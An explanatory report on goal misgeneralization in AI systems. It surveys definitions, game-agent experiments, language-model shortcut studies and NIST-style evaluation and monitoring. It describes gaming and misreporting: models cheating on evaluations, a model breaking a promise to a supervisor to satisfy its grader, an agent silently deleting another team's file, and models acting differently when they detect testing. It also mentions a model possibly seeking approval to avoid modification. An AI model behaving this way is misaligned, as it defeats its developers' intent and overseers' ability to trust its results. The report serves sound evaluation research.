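The parcel robot is invented, but researchers have trained real systems that fail in the same way. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) formally defined the failure and deliberately produced it in systems that played simple video games. They trained these systems by reinforcement learning, in which a system acts and receives rewards.

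### Agents and devices

Under this definition, a trained system misgeneralizes its goal if, in conditions unlike those of training, it earns little reward and behaves more like an agent than like a device. Here, an agent acts to bring about a particular result, while a device follows a fixed rule for reacting to what is in front of it, such as "turn left at every wall".

To decide between the two, one asks how probable each explanation makes the behavior. Let τ (tau) stand for a trajectory, the full record of what the system did in one attempt. Then:

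p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) · η_agent(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) · η_device(d)

R is a possible reward and d a possible device. The weight η is how plausible each one seemed before anyone observed the system, and p(τ | R) is the probability that an agent pursuing R would produce that trajectory. Both formulas are weighted averages, which is why Langosco and colleagues call them the agent mixture and the device mixture. The behavior counts as goal-directed if p_agent(τ) is greater than p_device(τ), on average over the system's trajectories. By Bayes' rule, the updated plausibility of each goal R is proportional to p(τ | R) · η_agent(R).

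Suppose somebody starts the parcel robot from twenty places in the new building, and it takes twenty routes that all end at the entrance. A fixed rule about turning would hardly ever produce this result, and neither would an agent trying to deliver to the desk. An agent trying to deliver to the entrance would produce it almost every time. So the robot is an agent, its learned goal is the entrance, and its reward is low.

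Langosco and colleagues tested the formulas on scripted paths through a grid of 20 by 20 squares. One script always took the shortest route to the place where the goal used to be, and the calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent had produced its paths. Another script imitated a system that had memorized a single route and wandered at random anywhere else, and its probability of being an agent was only 0.07. The formulas therefore distinguished a wrong goal from lost skill in this simple case. For larger environments, the calculation quickly becomes intractable, and the starting weights are hard to choose. In the video games, the researchers proposed a learned goal for each agent by watching what it did.

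They also suggest two necessary conditions for the failure. Training must be varied enough to teach skills that still work in new conditions, because otherwise the system only memorizes sequences of actions. There must also be a proxy that stops matching the intended goal in the new conditions. Both conditions are common, but they do not guarantee the failure. Much depends on which goal is easier for the system to learn. A proxy may be simpler to recognize than the intended goal, or it may come up more often and so give the system more to learn from.

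### Coins, cheese and keys

In CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on computer-generated levels with the coin always at the far right, next to a wall, and tested it on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agent still dodged enemies as well as before, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

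They then trained more agents with the coin placed at random in some levels. Doing this in just 2 percent of levels greatly improved the agents' pursuit of the coin, and more randomization helped further. This is encouraging if developers can guess which feature of training to vary. The original levels already had different layouts and enemies, which taught the agent to run and jump, but the coin's position stayed fixed.

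To test whether the agent had learned to reach the end wall, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent went through it and kept moving right in all 114 cases where it got that far, so "move right" is a better description of the learned goal than "reach the wall". But the estimates of the critic, the part of the training system that predicts future reward, were highest just in front of the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. The agent and the critic had therefore learned different proxies in place of the coin.

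The same team trained a mouse to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse went to the corner. A little variety helped less here. The researchers let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner and gradually enlarged the region, but the mouse kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

In a second maze, the reward was a yellow diagonal line in a random place. At test time, the maze contained only a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went for the gem 89 percent of the time in 102 trials, excluding those in which it had to cross the line to reach the gem. This clearly shows a preference for color over shape. Whether it shows a *wrong* goal depends on what the developers wanted, because the training reward doesn't determine whether a yellow gem or a red line is the better substitute for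 a yellow line. The researchers acknowledge this, and call the result goal misgeneralization only if the agent was meant to collect lines.

Keys and Chests is a maze in which the agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and opening a chest uses up a key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. Test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys shown in its inventory in the corner of the screen. This slightly weakens the case for goal misgeneralization, because an agent that mistakes its inventory for part of the maze has lost some skill as well.

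### The ability to do the right thing

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, extended the idea beyond reinforcement learning. In their definition, a system is *capable* of a task in some setting if a small amount of tuning would make it do the task well there, compared with learning the task from scratch. Its behavior is *consistent with a goal* if it already does the corresponding task well with no tuning at all. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in the test setting, three things hold:

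- The system has the capabilities needed for the intended goal.
- Its behavior is not consistent with the intended goal.
- Its behavior is consistent with some other goal.

Nothing here requires the system to contain a representation of its goal.

The requirement that the system could achieve the intended goal is new. If the parcel robot could not climb stairs or use an elevator, it would still move purposefully to the entrance of the new building and earn no points, so it would meet the definition by Langosco and colleagues. Under the newer definition, the robot lacks capability, since no small adjustment would get it to the third floor. The newer definition fits the intuition better, but it relies on the vague phrase "quickly tuned", and Shah and colleagues call their account of capability provisional.

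Shah and colleagues took one example from another team's project, which was not designed to demonstrate the failure. An agent in a three-dimensional world had to visit colored spheres in the right order, gaining reward for each correct sphere and losing some for each wrong one. In training it often had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow that partner. For the test, Shah and colleagues paired it with a partner that always took a wrong order. The agent followed this partner, avoiding obstacles skillfully and losing more and more reward, even though it could observe its past rewards. It did far worse than an agent moving at random.

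In another example, an agent collected apples while monsters chased it, and could pick up shields for protection. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present. In test episodes of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters but kept gathering shields when it should have been gathering apples. It still collected some apples, so its learned goal was somewhere between the intended one and "shields above all". Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step episodes.

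The third example is Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters (the adjustable values that training sets). The researchers gave it a prompt with ten sample dialogues about evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. Each sample had two unknowns, and the computer asked for both values before answering. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. But given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?" before giving the answer. The prompt had told it to provide the value once all the variables were known, so the question was clearly unintended, and Gopher could clearly still ask questions and add. However, "ask at least one question" is a very minimal goal, and Gopher picked it up from ten examples in a prompt, with no further training.

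Most of these cases were designed to produce the failure, as Shah and colleagues point out, so they show that it is possible but give little idea of how common it is. All the systems are also long out of date.

### Wrong goal, lost skill and wrong reward

The agent that followed its partner also provides an example of a capability failure. When the researchers flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. The reward was correct in both tests, and the agent failed both, but it lost very little reward when it was disoriented and a great deal when it competently followed the wrong partner.

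One example of a misspecified objective comes from the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) takes it from earlier experiments by Ibarz and colleagues. The player must cross a ladder to get a key. The agent was trained with a learned reward model, which gave points for positions from which success was likely. The top of the ladder was such a position, so the agent climbed up and stayed there indefinitely.

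This looks very much like Keys and Chests, because both agents treated a means as the end. But training in the maze rewarded only opening chests, and the agent came to pursue keys anyway. The Atari training did reward standing on the ladder, so that agent learned what it was trained to do.

| | Following the wrong partner | Upside-down view | Staying on the ladder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of failure | Goal misgeneralization | Capability failure | Misspecified objective |
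| Was the training reward correct? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Skill | Kept | Lost | Kept |
| Score on the training reward when it fails | Low | Low | High |

The last row is a test that Langosco and colleagues suggest. A system that exploits a faulty reward scores well on that reward, whereas a system that has learned the wrong goal scores badly on a correct one. The test requires knowing what the training reward was, which may be unclear for language models. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Perhaps it had learned "give an informative answer" from harmless questions and applied that to a harmful one, which would be goal misgeneralization. But during training, its developers had told the people rating its answers to put helpfulness first, so the raters may have preferred such advice. Shah and colleagues list it only as a possible example.

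The skill row also needs evidence. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) scores agents on both the true reward and the suspected proxy, but does not use the proxy in training. If reward falls while the proxy score stays high, the agent has kept at least enough skill to pursue the proxy. How far such checks can separate goals from skill is disputed.

### Why one goal wins

When two goals fit the training data equally well, something other than the data determines which one a system learns. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this goal-environment ambiguity and proves that training in an ambiguous environment may result in goal misgeneralization. The result is general, but it doesn't predict which goal a system will learn.

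Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analyze a simple model of the choice. They treat a system as a mixture of fixed policies, where a policy is a way of behaving. Policy i has a share w_i of the system's behavior and earns an average reward r_i. The share depends on an adjustable score, and training raises that score at the rate

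w_i × (r_i − average reward of the whole mixture)

Policies that earn less than the best ones die out, but policies that tie for best can still grow at different rates. Suppose that early in training the parcel robot heads for the entrance 30 percent of the time and for the desk 10 percent of the time, earning one point either way, and wanders without earning anything the other 60 percent. The average reward is 0.4, so each successful policy earns 0.6 more than average. The score for "entrance" rises at a rate of 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, and the score for "desk" at 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. Although the two policies earn the same reward, the one that started ahead pulls further ahead until the wandering stops. A small initial bias toward the proxy can therefore grow even though the reward never favors it.

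The same researchers built a language model to demonstrate such selection. They taught Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, to answer multiple-choice science questions as one of two characters. "Alice" answered questions labeled A and refused those labeled B, and "Bob" did the reverse. The questions were identical under both labels. At first the model played each character about half the time and scored 0.40 on each set. The researchers then trained it with reinforcement learning on questions labeled A only, rewarding correct answers. Accuracy under A rose to 0.63, close to the original model's 0.65, and accuracy under B fell to zero. Training on B had the opposite effect.

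This experiment shows more clearly than most that the model kept its skill, because it could answer the questions it refused. It is much weaker evidence of a *learned* goal, since the researchers installed both characters by hand. They describe the construction as artificial and present it as a demonstration that such failures can exist. One variation is still worrying. The researchers gave a model different behavior for tasks from different years, and training it on 2026 tasks repaired its work on those tasks without improving its work on 2027 tasks.

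Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, let the goals emerge from training. They trained 108 maze agents to reach an object of a given color and shape, such as a red cross. Twelve trained on one object, and the other 96 trained on one and then another. Every agent was then tested on 276 pairs of objects, including colors and shapes it had never seen, in 100 mazes per pair. Training did not specify which object to choose when two were present, so the choices could have been erratic.

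The researchers gave each object a single score for each agent, based on three quarters of the pairs, and used the scores to predict which object the agent would prefer in the remaining pairs. The predictions were right 89.73 percent of the time. This is good evidence that these agents had something worth calling a learned goal, because a few numbers predicted their choices in pairs that weren't used to set the scores.

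Shape generally mattered more than color, the reverse of the yellow gem result, so it would be unwise to rely on a general rule about which features agents prefer. Preferences from the first stage of training also persisted through the second, even when the new goal shared no features with the old one, so an agent's latest objective was a poor guide to what it would pursue.

Early training may also help prevent goal misgeneralization. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) tests this with the language model GLM-4.5-Air. The model first trained on 190 million tokens (word fragments) of text about a "Charter" of principles, then on examples in which following the Charter and maximizing profit always led to the same action. In tests where the two motives called for different actions, the earlier text had some influence on which one the model followed. The method was less effective when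 the model had read descriptions of a behavior but had seen no direct examples of it.

### Shortcuts in language models

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) describe a closer counterpart of CoinRun for language models in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*. They converted school math problems into multiple-choice questions and trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on 1,266 of them. In one version of the training, the correct answer was always option A. In the control, the researchers shuffled the options. Every reward was correct in both versions. They tested the trained models on 135 new problems with shuffled options.

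Qwen2.5-1.5B scored about 67 percent after the shuffled training and chose A a third of the time. After the training in which A was always correct, it scored about 26 percent, roughly chance, and chose A 99 percent of the time. The larger Qwen models kept high accuracy under the same training, so the failure is not inevitable even when the proxy is perfect.

The models wrote out their reasoning before answering, so their reasoning could be checked separately from their final answers. On a problem that asked how much more one juice box cost than another, a model correctly worked out 2 dollars, which was option D, and then selected A. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar call this reasoning-answer decoupling. A strict check on the numbers in the reasoning found it in 29 percent of the test problems for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 19 percent for Qwen2.5-3B. A second language model, acting as judge, put the rates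 at 43 and 66 percent. The rates differ widely, but even the lower ones show skill that the accuracy score missed.

The habit also spread beyond math. In a question about choosing a career, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose "earning money by killing people" in 84 percent of 50 attempts when that was option A, and never when it was option B. Another 200 steps of training on shuffled math problems reduced the rate only to 70 percent. This shows that the model followed the option's position rather than its content. The result comes from a single prompt and the most susceptible model, and Mishra and colleagues do not treat it as evidence about the model's values.

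Under the definition by Shah and colleagues, "choose A" can be a goal if the model could have answered correctly, and calling it one seems fair for the models with correct reasoning. But the rule is also close to a pure device, so the comparison of agents and devices would probably not classify it as a goal. The study gives firm evidence that models learned a wrong rule from a correct reward, but much weaker evidence that they pursue an outcome.

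Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, looked for shortcuts in the steps an agent takes to reach its answer. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, which could search the web or run Python code, on 500 factual questions and 500 math problems. In each run, they attached an irrelevant cue, such as a label resembling a web index entry, to the factual questions. They tested the agent on math problems with and without the cue.

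The agent searched the web on 40.1 percent of school math problems with the web label and 0.9 percent of the same problems without it. Accuracy hardly changed, at 83.0 percent with the label and 84.4 percent without. When the researchers attached programming cues to the math problems instead, the agent did not start running Python on factual questions. It had barely improved at math during training, while its factual accuracy had risen from about 45 to 75 percent. This fits the condition that a system must learn a skill before it can misapply it.

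Counterexamples in training helped here too, but far more were needed than in CoinRun. In tests with a different cue, the effect persisted when 80 percent of the training questions with the cue were factual, and almost disappeared at 70 percent. Penalizing unnecessary searches during training also removed it.

This study provides the weakest evidence of a wrong goal among the recent studies. The agent still tried to solve the math problem and usually did, so the reward for a correct answer barely fell. It had learned the wrong behavior for when to use a tool. The researchers also ran each condition with only one random seed, so some of the smaller differences may be noise.

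### Pleasing the grader

In every training run that uses automatic scoring, the scorer's approval is an available proxy for the intended goal. A coding model that has learned to satisfy its grader will behave identically to one that has learned to do what its developers want, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell the two apart. The team, from OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research, tested snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

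The researchers trained two copies of each snapshot on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and memos, rather than describing the grader's preferences in the prompt, because a capable model may recognize that setup as a test. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other's, these preferences are reversed. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that required them to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but that they could finish only by using it.

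The late snapshot broke its promise 87 percent of the time when it had read that the grader rewards completion, and 9 percent of the time when it had read that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier snapshot the figures were 40 and 24 percent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 points during training. The researchers also checked the method on models they had trained to please users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party every time.

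This is much better evidence of a learned goal than a habit of choosing A would be. The researchers changed what the model believed about the grader without changing the task, and its behavior changed to match, as one would expect if it were pursuing the grader's approval. However, the documents may have differed in ways the researchers did not notice, and the results apply only to the kinds of task they tested. The method also does not show whether the model values approval for its own sake. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account, that a model might seek approval to protect some other objective, for instance by avoiding modification.

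It is less clear that this is goal *misgeneralization*, because graders for coding tasks are often flawed. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) gives language models that write hard-coded solutions just to pass the tests as an example of a faulty reward. If o3's graders sometimes rewarded that kind of solution, the model partly learned what it was rewarded for, and the objective was misspecified. If the graders were always right, the model learned a wrong goal from a correct signal, which is misgeneralization. A real training run could easily involve both problems.

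The usual remedy is also harder to apply. In CoinRun, a few randomly placed coins were enough to teach the agent the difference between the coin and the end of the level. Developers can't do the equivalent here because the grader determines the reward, so whenever its judgment on a training task differs from what the developers intended, a model gets more reward for following the grader.

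## Whether a steady level of performance can hide a wrong goal

The CoinRun agent that Langosco and colleagues trained kept its skill when the coin was moved, but mostly ran past the coin. Whether it maintained its "level of performance", as NIST's definition of robustness requires, depends on which kind of performance the testers score. The following example, with imaginary agents and scores, illustrates the consequences.

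### Three agents and two measures

Three agents have learned to play a game like CoinRun in levels where the coin was always at the far right. Each now plays 1,000 more levels of that kind and 1,000 changed levels, which have new scenery and the coin in a random place. The intended-goal agent learned to collect the coin, and the wrong-goal agent learned to run to the right-hand end. The incompetent agent could have learned either goal, but the new scenery confuses it and it falls into pits in most of the changed levels.

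The testers score every level on two measures. The agent earns a point on Measure 1 if it finishes, meaning it reaches the coin or the end of the level without dying or getting stuck. It earns a point on Measure 2 if it collects the coin. Touching the coin ends the level, as in the real game, so an agent that collects the coin has also finished. The table also gives the robustness gap on each measure.

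| Agent | Measure 1 (finishing), familiar | Measure 1, changed | Gap | Measure 2 (coin), familiar | Measure 2, changed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended goal | 97% | 95% | 2 points | 97% | 95% | 2 points |
| Wrong goal | 97% | 95% | 2 points | 97% | 30% | 67 points |
| Incompetent | 97% | 30% | 67 points | 97% | 30% | 67 points |

If the testers accept a drop of up to 5 points, the wrong-goal agent passes on measure 1. Its scores there are identical to the intended-goal agent's, so playing a million levels instead of a thousand would not tell them apart. On measure 2 it fails by a wide margin, but the incompetent agent also fails, with exactly the same gap.

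This difference matters when someone has to fix the problem. The incompetent agent needs training with unfamiliar scenery, which would not help the wrong-goal agent. That agent already handles the scenery and needs training on levels where the coin is somewhere else. A team that had only measure 2 would know something was wrong but would have to guess at the remedy.

Only the two measures together distinguish all three agents. They also need to be reported separately, because averaging them would blur the distinction again. The wrong-goal agent averages 62.5 percent in changed levels, and so would an agent that had lost about a third of its skill, finished 625 levels and collected the coin in each.

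Langosco and colleagues kept a similar pair of counts, but they counted deaths and dead ends in levels like those used in training, and missed coins in levels where the coin had moved. This was reasonable because only the coin's position differed, so there was little reason for the agent to become less skilled. When the surroundings also change, as in the constructed example, a skill score from familiar levels is of little use, since even the incompetent agent scores 97 percent on them.

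Suppose, finally, that the testers never try a changed level. All three agents then score 97 percent on both measures, and all three pass.

### What a test needs

The example suggests that testers need three things to recognize goal misgeneralization: a measure tied to the intended goal, here whether the agent reaches the coin; test conditions in which the intended goal and the proxy call for different behavior; and a measure of capability in those same conditions. If either of the first two is missing, an agent with the wrong goal passes. If only the third is missing, the agent fails, but testers can mistake the failure for a lack of capability.

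Changing a level does not always make it a separating case. The wrong-goal agent collected 300 coins in the changed levels, but it could have done so only because they lay on its way to the right. To account for this, Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent would run into the coin if it could not see it. Their real agent missed the coin somewhat less often than such an agent would, even when every training level had the coin at the end. It may therefore have had a slight tendency to go for the coin, which the count of misses alone would not have shown. In the constructed example, if an agent that could not see coins would also have collected 300, the 30 percent score is no evidence that the wrong-goal agent pursues them.

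Separating cases also have to be numerous enough, or reported on their own. Let f be the share of changed levels in a mixed test. The wrong-goal agent's score on measure 2 is then

97 − 67f

in percentage points, and its gap is 67f. With a limit of 5 points, it passes whenever f is below 5/67, or about 7.5 percent. A test of 1,000 levels could include 70 changed ones and the agent would still pass, with a gap of 4.7 points, although it missed the coin in 49 of those 70. NIST's optional breakdown of results by data segment would bring this out, provided that somebody had thought of the coin's position as a segment.

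Capability is easier to measure. Testers can count how often an agent finishes a level without suspecting that it prefers the right-hand side. A score for the suspected proxy, such as how often the agent reaches the end wall, tells them more because it helps identify the wrong goal, but they have to suspect the right proxy first. Similarly, to create separating cases, someone has to notice that the coin never moved in training, or else move things at random and hope that this exposes the wrong goal.

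Shah and colleagues required much the same evidence when they selected their examples of goal misgeneralization. The system had to behave badly in the new setting while still showing clear capabilities there, and it had to score close to the best possible on some non-trivial task. The wrong-goal agent meets these requirements, with "reach the coin or the end" as the task. But collecting the coin may take skills that finishing a level doesn't, such as a jump to a high ledge that the agent has never had to make. The 95 percent is strong evidence that the agent could do what its developers wanted, and a little further training with the coin in other places would show whether it can.

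### The 650 levels that end in the wrong place

In the changed levels, the wrong-goal agent finishes 950 times and collects 300 coins. In 650 levels it competently reaches the wrong place, and in the other 50 it dies or gets stuck. The incompetent agent dies or gets stuck in 700. Both agents miss 700 coins, and measure 2 counts every miss the same way.

Whether the misses are equally bad depends on what they cost. If a is the harm done by a capable arrival at the wrong place and b the harm done by dying or getting stuck, the totals are

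wrong-goal agent: 650a + 50b

incompetent agent: 700b

so the wrong-goal agent does more harm exactly when a is greater than b. In a video game both are zero. For the parcel robot they could be far apart. A robot that stalls at a door still has the parcel, and somebody will find it. A robot that leaves medicine at an unattended entrance has handed it to whoever walks past.

Langosco and colleagues argue that an agent that capably pursues the wrong objective could do much more harm than an incompetent one. It can use its capabilities to reach arbitrarily bad states, whereas incompetence brings only the risk of accidents. The agent that followed its misleading partner in the experiment by Shah and colleagues is a small example. But accidents can also be serious, and a heavy robot that falls down the stairs can do more harm than one that puts parcels in the wrong room. The argument holds for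 systems with many ways to affect the world, but less clearly for simple machines.

NIST's clause on minimizing harm to people in an unexpected setting would cover only some of the 650 arrivals, although it seems to be written for this problem. If the robot's owners had listed buildings with upstairs reception desks among the expected settings, the clause would not literally apply. NIST presumably cares as much about harm in expected settings and relies on its other requirements there. The harm also has to be to people, which includes a patient going without medicine but hardly a missing box of printer paper. NIST's definition of a safe system does extend to property, but only "under defined conditions".

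So the number of arrivals that the clause covers depends on what was in the parcels. Judging failures by their harm is a sensible way to rank their importance, but a poor way to discover a wrong goal. The box of printer paper at the entrance is as good a sign of what the robot has learned as the medicine is, and it does much less harm. An organization that investigated only harmful deliveries would ignore most of its evidence, probably including the earliest.

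### What "performance" refers to

An obvious objection is that nobody who wanted coins would score an agent on measure 1. In NIST's definition, "performance" plainly means performance at the intended task, and by that standard the wrong-goal agent has dropped from 97 to 30 percent and isn't robust. On this view, the example shows only that a badly chosen measure gives misleading results, which is true of any definition.

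Much of the text supports the objection. NIST wants monitoring to confirm that a system is "performing as intended", and its section on safety recommends being able to shut down or modify systems that deviate from "intended or expected functionality". One version of the ISO/IEC quality model for AI explains performance in terms of "the intended tasks". NIST should therefore be read as caring whether a system does its job. On that reading, the definition does cover goal misgeneralization, although it doesn't distinguish it from incompetence.

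However, the definition must also apply to systems in use, where performance on the intended task is often the hardest thing to score. A game can record whether the agent touched the coin, but a bank finds out years later whether a borrower repaid a mortgage, and never finds out whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid one. Organizations therefore monitor what they can see in the meantime, such as speed, error messages, completed transactions and complaints. Most of these are closer to measure 1 than to measure 2.

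*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST study, draws on three workshops and 87 papers to describe how organizations check AI systems after release. Two of its six categories of monitoring are "functionality", which checks whether the system continues to work as intended, and "operational", which checks whether it maintains consistent service across its infrastructure. An agent pursuing the wrong goal would do very well on operational monitoring, so it is useful that the study separates the two. But validated methods are still at an early stage, and checking functionality requires some record of what the right result would have been, known as ground truth. Mondaq's *Monitoring AI Systems in Production*, an article about the same research, identifies the lack of ground truth as one of the main obstacles, since reliable records are often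 unavailable at scale in live operation.

Testing before release cannot fully make up for this. As Rao and colleagues point out, it mostly takes place in controlled environments that leave out the dynamics of real use, and some models have detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently elsewhere. With such a model, even a well-designed test in which the intended goal and the wrong goal lead to different behavior may produce a misleading result.

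A common substitute for ground truth is to watch for drift, which is a change in the data that go into a system or in the outputs that come out of it. IBM, in its advice on monitoring models, mentions the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares two sets of values. Let F(x) be the share of values no greater than x. The test statistic is

D = the largest difference, over all x, between F_before(x) and F_after(x)

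so D is 0 when the two distributions match and 1 when they do not overlap at all.

Two parcel robots, again with invented numbers, illustrate what this could do. In the old buildings, where reception is just inside the entrance, both robots take one to three minutes per trip. Their owner then sends them to a building with reception on the third floor. The robot that heads for the entrance still takes one to three minutes, so D stays near 0. The robot that heads for the desk has to wait for the elevator and takes five to eight minutes, so D is 1. A monitor that tracks trip times would raise an alarm only about the robot that is delivering the parcels. Monitoring inputs would do better, since the new building looks different to both robots and the alarm would at least prompt someone to check, but it would not identify the robot with the wrong goal.

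IBM also recommends checking a model's predictions against the ground truth, perhaps by hand, and this is the answer to the problem where it is feasible. Its feasibility depends on how often the intended goal and the one the system pursues lead to different results. If a robot delivers correctly only 30 percent of the time, five randomly chosen deliveries would all be correct about once in 400 tries, so an afternoon of checking would almost certainly expose the problem. If only one delivery in a hundred goes to the wrong place, it takes 299 checks to have a 95 percent chance of catching one. Few offices would check that many parcels, but a hospital might check that many diagnoses.

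The objection is right that NIST's term "performance" ought to mean performance on the intended task. But defining it that way does not provide a score for the intended task, and the robustness gap is a difference between scores. If nobody can measure whether the system achieved its purpose, the steady performance that an organization reports will be a measure of something else.

### Agents that finish the task and cheat

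Some evaluators now score success and conduct separately, because current AI agents sometimes complete a task in ways that defeat its purpose. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks each, under three versions of the instructions, and audited all 1,518 runs individually. With the ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5 percent of the tasks on average. Excluding passes in which a model had cheated, for example by finding a published solution on the web, lowered the figure to 26.1 percent. The models had thus passed by cheating in about 15 percent of the runs with those instructions.

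Older figures were much lower. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman searched the records of past tests at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models for the US government. They found successful cheating in 0.1 to 4.8 percent of runs, depending on the benchmark and the type of cheating. The highest figure came from tasks in which the model was supposed to exploit a particular software vulnerability but crashed the target server instead. These figures are lower bounds and come from earlier models, so they don't necessarily conflict with the newer ones.

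The most recent comparison of models is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Its benchmark on reward hacking, a common name for this kind of cheating, measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Among 20 models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and its GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1 percent. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 percent and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports the highest rate, 62.8 percent, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Faisal also notes that the margins of error are wide. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1 percent of runs, with a range of 1.2 to 7.8 percent. Small differences near the top of the ranking therefore mean little, but the difference between 1 percent and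 60 percent is meaningful.

These scores measure conduct, and a low one doesn't show that a model finished many tasks. One of Faisal's scenarios shows why it is worth measuring both conduct and task completion. An agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and filed no report. This would have been an excellent result on a measure of free space.

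Cheating resembles goal misgeneralization in that a capable system does something its developers did not want. But cheating produces a high score, as exploiting a faulty reward does, while a wrong goal produces a low one. Suppose the constructed example has a fourth agent, which has found a bug in the game that registers a coin without anybody collecting it. The agent uses the bug in every level it finishes and scores 97 percent in familiar levels and 95 percent in changed ones on both measures, exactly the same as the intended-goal agent. The three conditions are enough to expose a wrong goal if the coin counter is accurate, but here it isn't.

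A cheating rate also does not show what a model has learned to pursue. The cause could be a misspecified objective or goal misgeneralization, as with the o3 snapshots that followed their grader's preferences, or the instructions may have been unclear. When Kouremetis added explicit prohibitions and warnings, the rate of cheating fell from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, so at least some of the models seem to have stopped once the rules were clear. However, four models cheated more under some of the stricter instructions.

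CAISI's researchers deliberately leave aside the question of motives. NIST explains in its longer account of their work that what matters for a measurement's validity is that a solution violates the evaluator's intent, whatever the model intended. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) likewise uses the word "cheating" without necessarily implying an intent to deceive. It also warns that cheating could mislead users about tasks whose success is hard to verify, a practical concern that applies equally to wrong goals.

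Scoring conduct has its own difficulty, because somebody must decide what counts as cheating, and both human reviewers and AI judges make mistakes. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids this problem by planting loopholes in a set of coding tasks so that a program can detect whenever an agent uses one. Like the moved coin, a planted loophole creates a situation in which passing the task's checks and fulfilling its intent require different actions, and it shows which the agent chose.

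## Whether validation catches a wrong goal

NIST's definition of robustness leaves organizations free to choose what they measure. Validation gives them less freedom, because the evidence has to show that a system meets the requirements for a specific intended use. This suggests a simple argument that the framework already covers goal misgeneralization:

1. To validate a system, an organization must confirm with objective evidence that it meets the requirements for its intended use.
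2. A system that has learned the wrong goal does not meet those requirements.
3. So an organization that validates its systems will catch the ones with wrong goals.

The conclusion follows if "confirm" works like "prove". Nobody can then confirm something false, so a company that approved the parcel robot never really validated it. But the company has good results and no way to tell that anything is missing. The argument helps the company only if we also assume that its evidence would have looked different if the robot had learned the wrong goal. That assumption can be false, and so can the claim about requirements.

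### Requirements, evidence and results

Requirements are often incomplete. If the parcel company requires only undamaged parcels and clear corridors, a robot that heads for the entrance passes in every building. Requiring delivery to the reception desk would help, but the robot could still pass on its average score while failing in the one building in a hundred whose desk is upstairs.

Research on training suggests a better way to write the requirement. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* compares training for the highest expected reward with training for the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is the gap between the best possible reward in an environment and the reward the system earns there. It proves that a system can come close to the highest expected reward and still have a wrong goal, but that the regret objective rules this out. The parcel robot, for example,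 loses only 0.01 points per parcel on average, but its regret in the upstairs building is 1 point. A company could likewise base its requirement on the worst building, although this would reveal the robot's wrong goal only if the company's list included a building with an upstairs desk.

The evidence also covers only the conditions that somebody tested. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, treats this as a question of what test results can identify. Let θ and θ′ be two hypotheses about what a system pursues. They are equivalent under a test if

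P_θ(D) = P_θ′(D) for every set of results D that the test could produce

where P is the probability of those results under each hypothesis. No rule for interpreting the results can then tell the two apart, however cleverly the evaluator applies it. A pass shows only that the system belongs to a class of systems that would all have passed. For the parcel robot, "heads for the desk" and "heads for the entrance" are equivalent under any test that uses only the old buildings.

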